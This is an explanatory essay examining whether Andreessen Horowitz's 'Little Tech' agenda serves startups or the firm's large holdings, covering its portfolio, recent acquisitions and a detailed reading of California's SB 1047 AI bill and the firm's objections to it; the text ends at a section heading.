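# Does Andreessen Horowitz speak for "Little Tech"? The criticism of the label and the firm's defence

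## What "Little Tech" means and what the critics object to

Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, is an American venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. "Little Tech" is its term for technology startups, as opposed to Big Tech, the largest established technology companies such as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. In July 2024 the founders published "The Little Tech Agenda", a short political programme in which they promised to defend startups against large competitors and hostile regulation. Critics replied within days that the firm was presenting its own interests as a defence of startups. The firm manages more than $90 billion and owns stakes in OpenAI, xAI and other very large companies.

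### How a venture capital firm earns its money

A venture capital firm buys shares in young private companies, mostly with other people's money. NYU Entrepreneurial Institute (2025) lists university endowments, pension funds and wealthy individuals as the usual investors, known as limited partners. They accept the risk because they hope to beat the stock market, by five to eight percentage points a year according to a16z's explanation of the business. The firm's partners put in little of their own money. The median venture manager contributes 1.7% of the fund, according to Carta's *New data*.

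The standard terms are "2 and 20", a yearly fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the profits. On a $100 million fund, the fee is $2 million a year, however the investments turn out. If the fund's companies bring in $300 million, the limited partners get their $100 million back and the firm keeps 20% of the remaining $200 million, or $40 million, leaving the fees aside. Holloway's *Carried Interest and Management Fees* explains that US tax law treats that share as a long-term capital gain, which is taxed at a much lower rate than ordinary income. Venture capitalists therefore follow capital gains taxation closely.

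A venture firm's profit on a startup exists only on paper until someone buys the startup or it lists on a stock exchange. Scott Kupor, then a16z's managing partner, described the odds to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, in October 2018. *On Startups, Platforms, and Innovation* (Kupor, 2019) reports that about half of the firm's investments fail, another 25–30% bring small returns, and a small minority has to pay for everything else. Stock market listings had made up about half of the profitable exits fifteen or twenty years earlier, but by 2018 acquisitions made up 80–90% of them. A venture firm therefore depends on the few startups that grow large, and it usually makes its profit by selling them to bigger companies.

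### The agenda as a text

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) define Little Tech as "our term for tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents". They set no limit on size, age or money raised, so the definition, read literally, covers both a two-person company and a private company worth billions. Their examples of the startup spirit range from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla.

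According to the piece, startups begin with weaker brands, fewer customers and less money than the companies they challenge. Some win anyway, become dominant, and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by lobbying for rules that newcomers cannot meet. This is regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is meant to restrain. The argument is that this leads to monopolies, then to slow productivity growth, and then to politics in which one group can gain only at another's expense. The proposed remedy is to encourage startups and stop large companies from using the government against them.

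The argument that regulation can favour large companies is sound. A rule that demands audits or legal reviews takes roughly the same number of staff hours at a small company as at a large one, and the large one can spare them. Kupor had made the same point to the FTC six years earlier. The agenda's evidence is thin, though. Andreessen and Horowitz cite high prices in education, health care and housing as "sure signs of regulatory capture", but they name no technology rule that an incumbent obtained. Their account is also awkward for a venture firm, because if successful startups come to seek capture, the firm's best investments will do so too, and the firm will profit as a shareholder.

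In the political part, Andreessen and Horowitz say they support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work "in good faith" with those in the middle. They write that a politician's party and views on other issues do not matter. They also claim that the firm's political efforts are "entirely focused on defending Little Tech", which evidence could contradict. Eleven days later, in *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates on Little Tech and announced which one they would back.

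The agenda mentions AI in only three sentences, which may surprise readers who know it from later fights over AI law. In one, Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators are about to treat AI as they have treated blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. In the others, they hope for factories built around automation and AI, and for new defence companies working on autonomous systems. They mention no AI bill, safety rule or state legislature.

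They list six complaints and six hopes, and acting on them would not always help the same people. Nearly any startup with something to sell to the government would gain if defence and intelligence agencies stopped favouring incumbents. Founders would gain if regulators stopped pressing banks to drop disfavoured customers. Most of the hopes are similarly broad: visas for skilled graduates, nuclear power, and looser rules in health care, education and housing. The complaints about blockchain and AI regulation concern startups in those two fields and their investors.

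Two of the complaints mainly concern investors. Andreessen and Horowitz object that agencies are blocking large companies from buying startups. In such a sale, the startup's shareholders are paid, the large company absorbs a possible rival, and the startups that stay independent face a stronger incumbent. They also object to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner has not yet sold. Founders with valuable shares might owe that tax, but a company of two engineers with no revenue has created no gains to tax. This is the only complaint in which Andreessen and Horowitz name the venture capital industry itself as a victim.

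The defence of both demands is that startups depend on investors earning returns. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said in *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), a Technology Policy Institute podcast, that "venture won't enter if it can't exit". The point is fair, and a founder who hopes to sell to Google will agree, but on this argument other startups benefit only indirectly, while the investor and the buyer benefit immediately. One of Andreessen and Horowitz's hopes is even broader, a government programme to help "US technology companies", which include Meta as well as startups, succeed abroad against China and a "regulation-crazed EU".

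### Who said it first

Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young startups in batches, was using the term a month before the agenda. On 3 June 2024 its chief executive described a trip to Washington to "be the voice of little tech" (Tan, 2024, *Why YC went to DC*). Later that month more than 140 AI founders signed a Y Combinator letter against SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, told Politico that the letter "represents the voice of 'Little Tech' in California" (*'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento*, 2024).

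Andreessen seems to have used the phrase before either of them. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes him speaking of advocacy "on behalf of Little Tech" in a conversation that the firm published a couple of months before the agenda. This is very likely the podcast episode of 5 April, *Politics & the Future of Tech with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2024). The earlier use does not prove that a16z coined the phrase, and both organisations may have picked it up elsewhere.

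The difference in how the two investors used the words matters more than who used them first. Tan asked Washington to force the largest companies to make their products work with competitors' products, to stop them from favouring their own services on their platforms, and to ban contracts that keep employees from joining a rival. The a16z agenda includes none of this, and its one specific demand about competition law is to let acquisitions through. Like a16z, Y Combinator makes its money from stakes in startups and gains when a large company buys one of them. So the venture business model does not by itself determine a16z's demands, and an investor can speak for Little Tech while asking for tougher rules on Big Tech.

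### The first critics

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, published the first full critique six days after the agenda. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) calls it "just a VC wish list" and dismisses the talk of misfits in garages as decoration. He argues that a16z's partners are financial managers whose political positions follow from what they own. They want the crypto industry to regulate itself and AI to be lightly regulated because they hold companies in both fields. They also want government contracts for those companies, which is why Karpf denies that they are real libertarians. He says they oppose Big Tech only where it competes with their startups, and are happy to sell startups to it "because that's a liquidity event", meaning a chance to turn shares into cash.

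The passage about buyouts is the strongest in the essay, because the agenda itself complains about blocked acquisitions. Karpf repeated the point in Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* in April 2025, saying that the advocates were defending Big Tech's right "to take over Little Tech firms" so that investors could cash out. Other parts are weaker. Karpf writes that the agenda's real enemy is an FTC that prevents outright fraud, and cites a memo in which the agency warned AI companies against false advertising, but Andreessen and Horowitz do not object to rules against fraud anywhere in the agenda. Karpf also predicted that the firm would replace the slogan before 2026, yet a16z was still building podcasts around it in the autumn of 2025.

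Farrell's essay *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*, published in Programmable Mutter the same month, is more patient with the firm. Farrell agrees that a16z is in part "talking its book", a finance phrase for praising what one already owns. He notes that Andreessen had acknowledged this, saying "obviously there's self-interest" since a16z is a venture firm that backs startups. In Farrell's view, the firm's founders want to fund companies that will displace today's incumbents and become monopolies themselves. But he thinks it is a mistake to see only cynicism, because "there is ideology at work here too", namely a belief that Silicon Valley's success and American power are the same cause.

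Farrell and Karpf disagree about AI. Farrell reasoned that startups could not afford to train large language models and would depend on the few companies that could, which left a16z badly placed and eager to "kneecap big companies like OpenAI". If he was right, a16z had a selfish reason to oppose the AI giants in 2024, and its advocacy might have helped small companies as a result. How well this argument holds depends on the firm's stakes in those same giants.

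### Three claims in one

The criticism usually arrives as a single accusation of hypocrisy. It contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- a16z is not small.
- Its interests differ from those of small startups.
- Its advocacy in practice serves large companies.

The fact that a16z is not small proves little, because Andreessen and Horowitz apply the word "little" to startups and never to their own firm, and a large body can represent small members, as trade unions and farmers' associations do. Small companies clearly need such representation. Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024) points out that young companies usually cannot afford powerful lobbyists. Perault told the Technology Policy Institute that he asked one company's general counsel how big the legal team was and learned that the counsel was the whole team. He conceded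 that a16z, being neither a founder nor an engineer, is "a strange voice" for Little Tech, but asked who else would speak for it.

Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, gave a similar account in a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*. He said big companies had long had people in Washington, but nobody there was specifically advocating for smaller builders. That overstates the gap, since Y Combinator hired Lowe in 2023 and Kupor had chaired the National Venture Capital Association before testifying in 2018. Still, it is plausible that five-person companies had too few advocates.

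The definition does not answer the claim about interests. Startups cannot vote out a16z the way union members can vote out their leaders, and the firm's obligations are to the investors in its funds. Perault has openly described his job as representing "the interests of our portfolio overall". He said that the firm listens to its companies but does not need their consensus, because a single company's short-term interest may conflict with the firm's long-term view. Startups outside the portfolio, some of which compete with companies in it, have no part in this arrangement.

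Perault's main reply is that the firm's funds run for ten years, so it wants AI products that people trust and gains nothing from a brief boom that ends in scandal. McCune goes further and tells lawmakers that the firm's interests are those of the United States, while admitting that this sounds like "pitching my book". The ten-year horizon is a good answer to the charge that the firm chases quick profits, but it does little to rebut the charge that investors and small startups want different things, because a patient investor still needs a few enormous winners.

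A rule that exempts small developers and binds only the few that build the most powerful AI models places no burden on most startups today, but it lowers the value to a fund of the one company that might grow large enough to be covered. Perault told The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that a law confined to a few companies is "the thing we fear most", because lawmakers would be accepting a concentrated market and helping to create it. A founder who plans to train a frontier model will share that fear, but most founders have no such plan and might reasonably prefer the exemption.

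The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, worries more than Perault does about secretive AI research, but he called it "clearly good" that someone is working against the concentration of AI in a few companies. Labenz is not wholly independent, because a16z had recently bought the network that carries the show. He disclosed this and said nobody had pressed him to invite Perault.

Whether the firm's advocacy serves large companies depends on its results, not on its definition of Little Tech or its motives. The firm's staff have softened the contrast between Little and Big Tech on which its agenda was built. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote of incumbents "out to strangle startup competition in the cradle". Perault says he does not think of Little Tech as necessarily adversarial to Big Tech, and cites a joint post on AI policy by a16z's founders and Microsoft's leadership as a sign of common ground. McCune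 says the two are "not always a hundred percent aligned". People outside the firm disagree about how wide the gap is. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Technology Association, the industry's largest trade group, said in January 2025 that Big and Little Tech "agree on everything" outside a few narrow areas. The early-stage investor Charles Hudson told Gazetteer SF that their priorities have diverged because companies like Google have grown too large to care about startups' problems.

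The two sides' interests meet most plainly in acquisitions. In Frazier, Perault and Patja's *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said that startups hope for a large buyer while the agenda's supporters complain of concentration, and asked which should give way. "I don't see a conflict there," Perault answered, saying the authorities should allow mergers that help competition and challenge those that harm it. Hardly anyone in antitrust would disagree with that principle, but there is dispute over which kind a given purchase by Google or Microsoft is. In the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz had already called the agencies' judgment on that question "punitive".

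## What the firm owns

The argument that a16z's interests differ from those of young companies rests on what else the firm owns, since the two would seldom conflict if it held only young companies. The fullest account of its holdings is Not Boring's *a16z* (January 2026), by Packy McCormick, a friend of the firm. He had advised its crypto arm for more than two years, and Andreessen is an investor in his fund. He also saw documents and returns that outsiders rarely see.

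### How large the firm is

In an August 2024 letter to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who introduced SB 1047, a16z (2024) said it had over $35 billion in committed capital. In January 2026 the firm announced that it had raised another $15 billion, which brought its assets under management to more than $90 billion.

Committed capital is the money that investors have promised to the funds, and it does not change with the value of the investments. Assets under management, as US regulators define them, are the current value of the holdings plus any promised money that the funds have not yet called in. Because these figures measure different things, they do not show that the firm grew two and a half times in seventeen months.

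Databricks, a data software company, shows how much committed capital and assets under management can differ. a16z led the company's first funding round, paying roughly $11 million for 24.9% at a valuation of $44 million. That investment still counts as $11 million of committed capital. By January 2026 Databricks was valued at $134 billion. a16z also joined every later round, and McCormick assumes for the sake of argument that it still owns about 15%, which would add some $20 billion to assets under management.

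A fairer comparison uses money raised. McCormick counts $6.2 billion up to 2017 and $32.9 billion from 2018 to 2024. The new $15 billion brings the total to about $54 billion, excluding some health funds. Most of the difference between that and $90 billion must be paper gains.

The firm is very large for its industry by any of these measures. In *Why Are We Here?*, the post announcing the raise, Horowitz (2026) said the new money was over 18% of all US venture capital for 2025. He justified the raise by saying America needs to "win the next 100 years of technology" and did not mention Little Tech.

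In August 2026 the firm also raised a $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund for startups that make chips, memory, networking gear and robots (Deutscher, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*). Three days later, George and Raghuram (2026) announced in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* that the firm's fifth growth fund had reached $8.5 billion.

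### Where the new money went

The growth fund, which buys stakes in private companies that are already large or growing fast, received $6.75 billion of the January money, or 45%. The funds for AI applications and for infrastructure got $1.7 billion each, the defence and industry fund $1.18 billion, and the health fund $700 million. Another $3 billion went to "other venture strategies". A spokesperson told Garfinkle (2026, *Andreessen Horowitz's shiny, new $15 billion*) that these included funds the firm had not yet launched.

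The total after August depends on whether the Machine Age Fund came out of the $3 billion. If it did, the total is now about $16.8 billion and the growth fund's share is 51%. If it was extra money, the total is $17.9 billion and the share is 48%. Either way, about half of the latest money is for companies past their early years. Large companies probably make up more of the portfolio than that, because some early investments have also become large, including Databricks, which entered the portfolio through an ordinary venture fund.

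### Counting companies and counting dollars

The firm's defenders and critics can both be right if the defenders say that most of its companies are small and the critics say that most of its money is in large ones. Suppose, in a hypothetical portfolio of 100 companies, the firm's stakes were worth $5 million each in 90 small companies and $500 million each in ten large ones. The small companies would be 90% of the portfolio by count but about 8% by value ($450 million of $5.45 billion).

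Now suppose one proposed law would cut the value of the large companies by a tenth, and another would halve the value of every small one. The first would cost the portfolio $500 million and the second $225 million. The second would be a catastrophe for ninety founders, but a firm that earns a share of the profits has more than twice as much financial reason to fight the first.

The real portfolio is at least as lopsided at its extremes. According to McCormick, Databricks alone made up 23% of the net value of all a16z's funds. Speedrun, the firm's twelve-week programme for new companies, invests up to $1 million in each, and McCormick puts an investment of that size at about 0.001% of the firm's assets.

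The value of the firm's holdings should therefore predict its interests better than the number of companies it holds, with two qualifications. First, the firm needs founders to keep choosing its money over a competitor's, and a reputation for selling out small companies would lose it deals. Second, stakes in small companies are worth more to a venture investor than their present price if one of those companies may become the next Databricks, though a burden on very large companies reduces that extra value too.

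### The large holdings

In January 2026 a16z had stakes in ten of the world's fifteen most valuable private companies: OpenAI, SpaceX, xAI, Databricks, Stripe, Revolut, Waymo, Wiz, Safe Superintelligence and Anduril. McCormick also listed the ten most valuable companies in each of the firm's first four growth funds, and the best-known companies appear in more than one of those lists.

| Company | Business | Growth funds with the company in their top ten |
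|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models, ChatGPT | Third, fourth |
| xAI | AI models, Grok | Third |
| SpaceX | Rockets, satellites, AI | Second, third, fourth |
| Databricks | Data software | First, second, fourth |
| Stripe | Online payments | All four |
| Waymo | Driverless taxis | First, fourth |
| Anduril | Weapons and defence systems | All four |

The lists rank companies by total value, so they do not show how much of each a16z owns. Its stake in OpenAI is probably a small percentage. *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the firm was one of several co-leaders of the round that OpenAI closed in the spring of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon committed $50 billion, much of it conditional, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. All the other investors together,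 including a16z, supplied only the remaining $12 billion.

Even a small stake in OpenAI is worth a great deal, though. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that by November new investors were buying in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anyone who had bought in the spring had a paper gain of more than 40%.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, so a16z's shares in it have presumably become SpaceX shares. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*. Within days, its shares rose enough for it to briefly overtake Amazon as the world's fifth most valuable company, TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* reported. Waymo is also an odd company to find in a Little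 Tech portfolio, because its controlling owner is Alphabet, the parent of Google.

These holdings undercut Henry Farrell's 2024 argument that a16z had a selfish reason to weaken OpenAI, because a firm that helps lead OpenAI's funding rounds gains when OpenAI grows. a16z may still want to weaken other giants. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, is missing from the list of ten, and Google competes with several companies on it.

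Databricks, which sells software to businesses and is not generally considered a frontier AI laboratory, was the firm's largest position in January, though critics tend to name OpenAI first. A rule aimed only at the developers of the most powerful models would affect a smaller share of the firm's holdings than one would expect from its best-known investments.

Andreessen also has a personal tie to Big Tech. He joined the board of Facebook, now Meta, in 2008, and shareholders re-elected him in May 2025. The firm's early investment in Facebook, $50 million at a $34 billion valuation, matters less now because the fund has distributed its shares to its investors. But as a director, Andreessen had a legal duty of loyalty to Meta when he and Horowitz wrote that incumbents were out to strangle startups.

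### Cursor and OpenRouter

Two of the firm's AI startups found buyers in the summer of 2026. One was Cursor, which makes a tool that writes software with AI. SpaceX agreed in June to buy it for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the purchase was meant to strengthen xAI. SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares, according to *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026), so Cursor's investors became SpaceX shareholders.

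OpenRouter runs a marketplace where customers can use many companies' AI models. Stripe agreed in August to buy it. The price was over $7 billion according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), and $8 billion according to Albergotti's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026). Months earlier, OpenRouter had raised money at a valuation of $1.3 billion.

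Together the two deals were worth over $8 billion to a16z, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. If nearly all of that is profit, the usual 20% share would bring the firm itself about $1.6 billion. Returns like these give the firm a financial reason to object to blocked acquisitions, as the agenda did.

The firm also owned part of both buyers. The deals illustrate the critics' point because a16z profits whether a startup succeeds independently or is bought by a larger company in the same portfolio. A rival coding tool or model marketplace outside the portfolio does not have that fallback.

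A defender would answer that neither buyer is one of the old incumbents. Stripe is a private company, and SpaceX was one of the agenda's examples of the startup spirit. On this view, Cursor gave a challenger in AI the means to compete with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is a reasonable account of competition among giants, but it stretches "Little Tech" to include a company that had just been worth more than Amazon.

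### The defence from capital needs

Erik Torenberg, who works at a16z, has made the fullest case for the firm's size. *The Case for Scaling Venture* (Torenberg, 2026) replies to Roelof Botha of Sequoia, another large venture firm, who holds that the number of winning startups each year is fixed and that too much money is chasing them. Torenberg counters that about 150 companies a year now reach $100 million in revenue, up from about 15. He adds that the biggest winners are now worth $1 trillion rather than $1 billion and stay private for longer, so private investors have to supply money that the stock market used to supply.

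Torenberg then turns to costs. OpenAI needs billions for computing hardware, and Periodic Labs, which wants to automate scientific research, needs to build laboratories. Internet startups in the 1990s entered an empty market, but new companies today face firms that have had thirty years to entrench themselves. He concludes that anyone who fights for Little Tech must be ready to "arm David against a handful of Goliaths".

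Much of this is right. A fund limited to $5 million cheques could not finance a new chipmaker or a serious competitor to Google's AI models, and Google's and Microsoft's customers would be worse off without such competitors.

Large holdings can even help small ones directly. Joe Connor, who founded the school-choice platform Odyssey, told McCormick about a problem with Stripe that his young company could not solve through normal channels. The firm put him on an email with Stripe's chief executive, who solved it at once. McCormick argues more generally that a large investor can pay once for recruiters, lobbyists and government contacts and share them among hundreds of companies. Most of the companies that use this help are young, and Speedrun keeps adding more. But the help goes to the firm's own companies, and a startup with the same Stripe problem and a different investor would not have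 received it.

The David and Goliath comparison is weak because several of the Davids are giants or are funded by giants. Torenberg's list of new winners consists of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Anduril and Waymo, and he writes that people now assume OpenAI and SpaceX will be trillion-dollar companies. Both have since reached that value. Amazon and Nvidia supplied most of OpenAI's funding, and Alphabet supplied most of Waymo's. The argument explains why a firm that backs challengers must be big. It gives no reason to think that challengers will want the same laws as a five-person company once they are giants, and the agenda itself predicts that they will not.

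Horowitz told McCormick that venture investors used to help a company reach $100 million in revenue and then hand it to investment banks, but that a16z now plans to serve companies well beyond that point. The firm has hired Raghu Raghuram, the former head of the software company VMware, to lead part of that work.

### A complaint about the small companies

Some criticism of the portfolio concerns its smaller companies. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, published a survey of 18 a16z investments in the same week as the January raise. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) describes gambling platforms, AI companion apps linked to suicide, and a company that sells AI help with cheating in job interviews. Another entry is Doublespeed, which received $1 million through Speedrun. It runs thousands of social media accounts from racks of real phones so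 that AI-generated advertising looks like ordinary people's posts.

Johnston chose the 18 companies for their notoriety and says they are not an overview of the portfolio, so they don't show how common such companies are in it. The firm's investments in them total hundreds of millions of dollars, at most around 1% of its assets. McCormick replies that Andreessen does not pick Speedrun companies and that a firm in this business must accept looking foolish sometimes, though he admits he disliked the investment in the cheating company.

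Johnston argues that weak regulation would let harmful startups prosper and that a16z would profit from them. This is a different charge from the one about the label. If Johnston is right, the firm's interests closely match those of some very small companies, and the public is harmed as a result. A reader could therefore accept the whole survey and still conclude that a16z represents Little Tech.

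### A conflict of interest

The holdings give a16z a conflict of interest, like that of a doctor who sends patients to a laboratory she owns. The patients may need every test she orders, but they should know she owns the laboratory, and they have reason to ask for a second opinion. Likewise, a lawmaker who hears a16z speak for startups should know that a quarter of the firm's net value was in one $134 billion company, and that the firm owns part of OpenAI and SpaceX.

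The firm's holdings don't show that its policy advice is wrong. A rule can be bad for both startups and OpenAI, and a firm that holds stakes in both would be right to oppose it and would also gain by doing so. A conflict of interest doesn't prove bad faith either, since investors usually buy what they already believe in. McCormick, who knows many people at the firm, is convinced that its talk about Little Tech is sincere. The holdings matter as evidence only when a policy would treat large and small developers differently, because the firm then has to choose between them.

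## The campaign against California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was designed to treat large and small developers differently. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco in the state senate, introduced the bill in February 2024, and a16z spent that summer fighting it in the name of startups. The campaign is good evidence that the firm defends startups if the bill would have burdened them, but it supports the critics if the bill would have burdened only companies like OpenAI.

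### What the bill required

The 3 July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's size.

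A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data). The threshold was 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with no minimum cost. Copies with smaller modifications counted as "derivatives", and the original developer had to guard against harm from them too.

Under SB 1047, the developer had to secure the model against theft before training, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify its compliance every year. It did not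 need a licence to train or release a model.

### The exchange of letters

Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, set out the firm's case on 19 June in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). He called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" that would drive most startups out of the state. Wiener (2024) published *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* on 1 July, and a16z's chief legal officer replied on 2 August.

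Wiener wrote that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". The firm answered that "even early-stage AI startups have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold" of $100 million, and cited several of its own companies that had raised well over that sum to train models. But the threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train a single model, and a startup that raises $150 million may spread it over several models, salaries and data. Training also had to take more than 10^26 FLOP, and Wiener pointed out that no publicly released model had passed that mark. In August 2024, the bill would therefore have covered an early-stage startup only if it used more computing to train a model than OpenAI or Google had used for any model they had released.

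The firm also wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. It used the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for a new model was more than three times as high.

If early-stage startups did routinely spend more than $100 million on training, the firm's "Little Tech" would include them, because the definition in its agenda has no size limit. But few lawmakers would picture such a company when they hear the phrase. In a footnote, the firm said that even well-funded AI startups have little left for lawyers after paying for computing, citing an article about OpenAI's possible $5 billion loss that year.

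The firm had a better argument about modified models. Wiener mentioned fine-tuning once, but wrote elsewhere in the letter that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. In fact, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have become a developer however little it spent. But the firm overstated the point by claiming that anyone who modifies a model "in any way will be subject to the law". The bill placed its duties on developers, and a company that made smaller changes would not have counted as one.

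Wiener's reply about jail was aimed mainly at Y Combinator, whose letter claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to anticipate misuse. He called this "categorically false", because perjury requires a knowing lie, not an honest mistake. Andreessen Horowitz conceded most of that, but still objected that a senior officer had to swear, under penalty of perjury, to the size of harms that a model "may reasonably cause". Lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates expensive and uninformative. That is a sensible objection to putting forecasts under oath, but it is a much narrower claim than Midha's warning in June that founders would "risk jail time".

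Wiener also made a mistake when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Under the bill's 3 July text, the Attorney General could sue over any breach. For breaches from 2026 on, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and up to 30% for repeat violations. The firm was right that the bill created new liability.

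The last dispute was about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. The firm said developers would need a "kill switch" even for models they no longer controlled. Wiener said the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Under the July text, a developer would not have had to shut down copies that strangers had downloaded. The text limited the duty to models "controlled by a developer" only for derivatives, which, read literally, supported the firm, but it also counted unmodified copies as derivatives.

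### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August, and both houses passed it at the end of the month. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The main differences between the July text and the one that the California Legislature passed are these:

| Provision | July text | Final text |
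|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, at any cost | 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, costing over $10 million |
| Yearly compliance document | Certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
| Penalty based on computing cost | Any violation | Violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Shutdown | Any covered model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
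| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of these changes addressed objections that a16z had raised two weeks earlier, though other companies had raised some of them too. The earlier audits ran counter to a16z's objections.

Three hypothetical companies illustrate whom the difference would have affected. Suppose 10^24 FLOP of training compute costs $1 million, so a model reaches 10^26 FLOP and a training cost of $100 million at the same time.

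A ten-person company that sells a legal research tool running on OpenAI's model would have had no safety duties under either the July or the August text, because it trains no models. It might have lost access to OpenAI's model if a court ordered a shutdown, but the July text allowed such an order only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The July text also gave the company some protection by requiring developers to publish a uniform price list for access to their models. Wiener removed that requirement in August after complaints from startups and larger companies.

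A company that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open-weight model would have bought 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth of the 3 × 10^25 threshold, so it would not have been a developer under either version of the bill. But the July version could have come to cover such companies. If computing became ten times cheaper, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $3 million instead of $30 million, and from 2027 a new state agency, whose discretion the firm had warned about, could also have lowered the FLOP threshold. The $10 million minimum, which no agency could change, removed that risk.

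The third company, which spends $300 million training its own model, is the only one of the three that a16z's campaign protected directly. It is a developer under both texts, so it would have needed the protocol, the tests, the shutdown capability and the auditor, and its first penalty could have reached $30 million. Under the final text, it would not have had to swear the oath, and it would have faced the penalty only if a violation led to harm or an imminent risk. A safety team costing $3 million a year would add 1% to what it spent on computing. A company with one model and no revenue might still find the legal risk frightening, and a California Assembly committee later added a revenue test to a successor bill "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

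### Growing compute and the dollar threshold

The firm replied that such examples would soon be out of date. The August letter compared the bill's thresholds to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would cover today's smartphones, and called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many startups.

The comparison is a valid argument against a threshold set only in FLOP, but SB 1047 also set one in dollars. Once computing became cheap enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million, the bill would no longer cover that model. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the final text let a state agency change the FLOP threshold but not the dollar threshold, which rose with inflation. Midha objected that nobody knew whether training costs included salaries or data, but the July text counted only the cost of computing power.

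The letter's own figures still partly support the argument. It cites 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute and Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. If the price of computing therefore halves every two years, spending per model multiplies by about 2.9 each year. A startup that spent $10 million on a model in 2024 and kept pace would spend $29 million in 2025, $84 million in 2026 and $244 million in 2027, when it would become a developer under the bill but would no longer be small. A startup that fell behind the leaders and trained a 10^26 FLOP model in 2028 for $25 million would never have come under the bill.

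### The indirect harm to startups

A better argument against the bill is that it could have hurt companies that had no duties under it. The company with the $2 million budget depends on someone else publishing a strong model. Both texts required publishers of large enough models to guard against harm from copies that strangers had modified, although the publishers could not recall those copies or monitor their use. A cautious publisher might have kept its largest models private. Startups would then have had to rent models from closed providers such as OpenAI, at those providers' prices.

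The argument that the bill would hurt startups by discouraging the release of open-weight models does not depend on claims about prison or kill switches. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that without open-source AI "start-ups will just die", and academics at the University of California signed a letter with similar concerns. The likely damage was narrower. The bill did not cover models below its thresholds, and the final text excluded harms that the developer's release had not materially enabled. Startups risked losing the newest and largest open-weight models, though it is unclear how many would have gone unpublished.

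Some of the companies that signed Y Combinator's letter were in health care and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Their signatures show that a16z did not invent the opposition among startups, but they are weaker evidence that the bill would have hurt startups, because the letter contained the false claim about jail.

### The campaign

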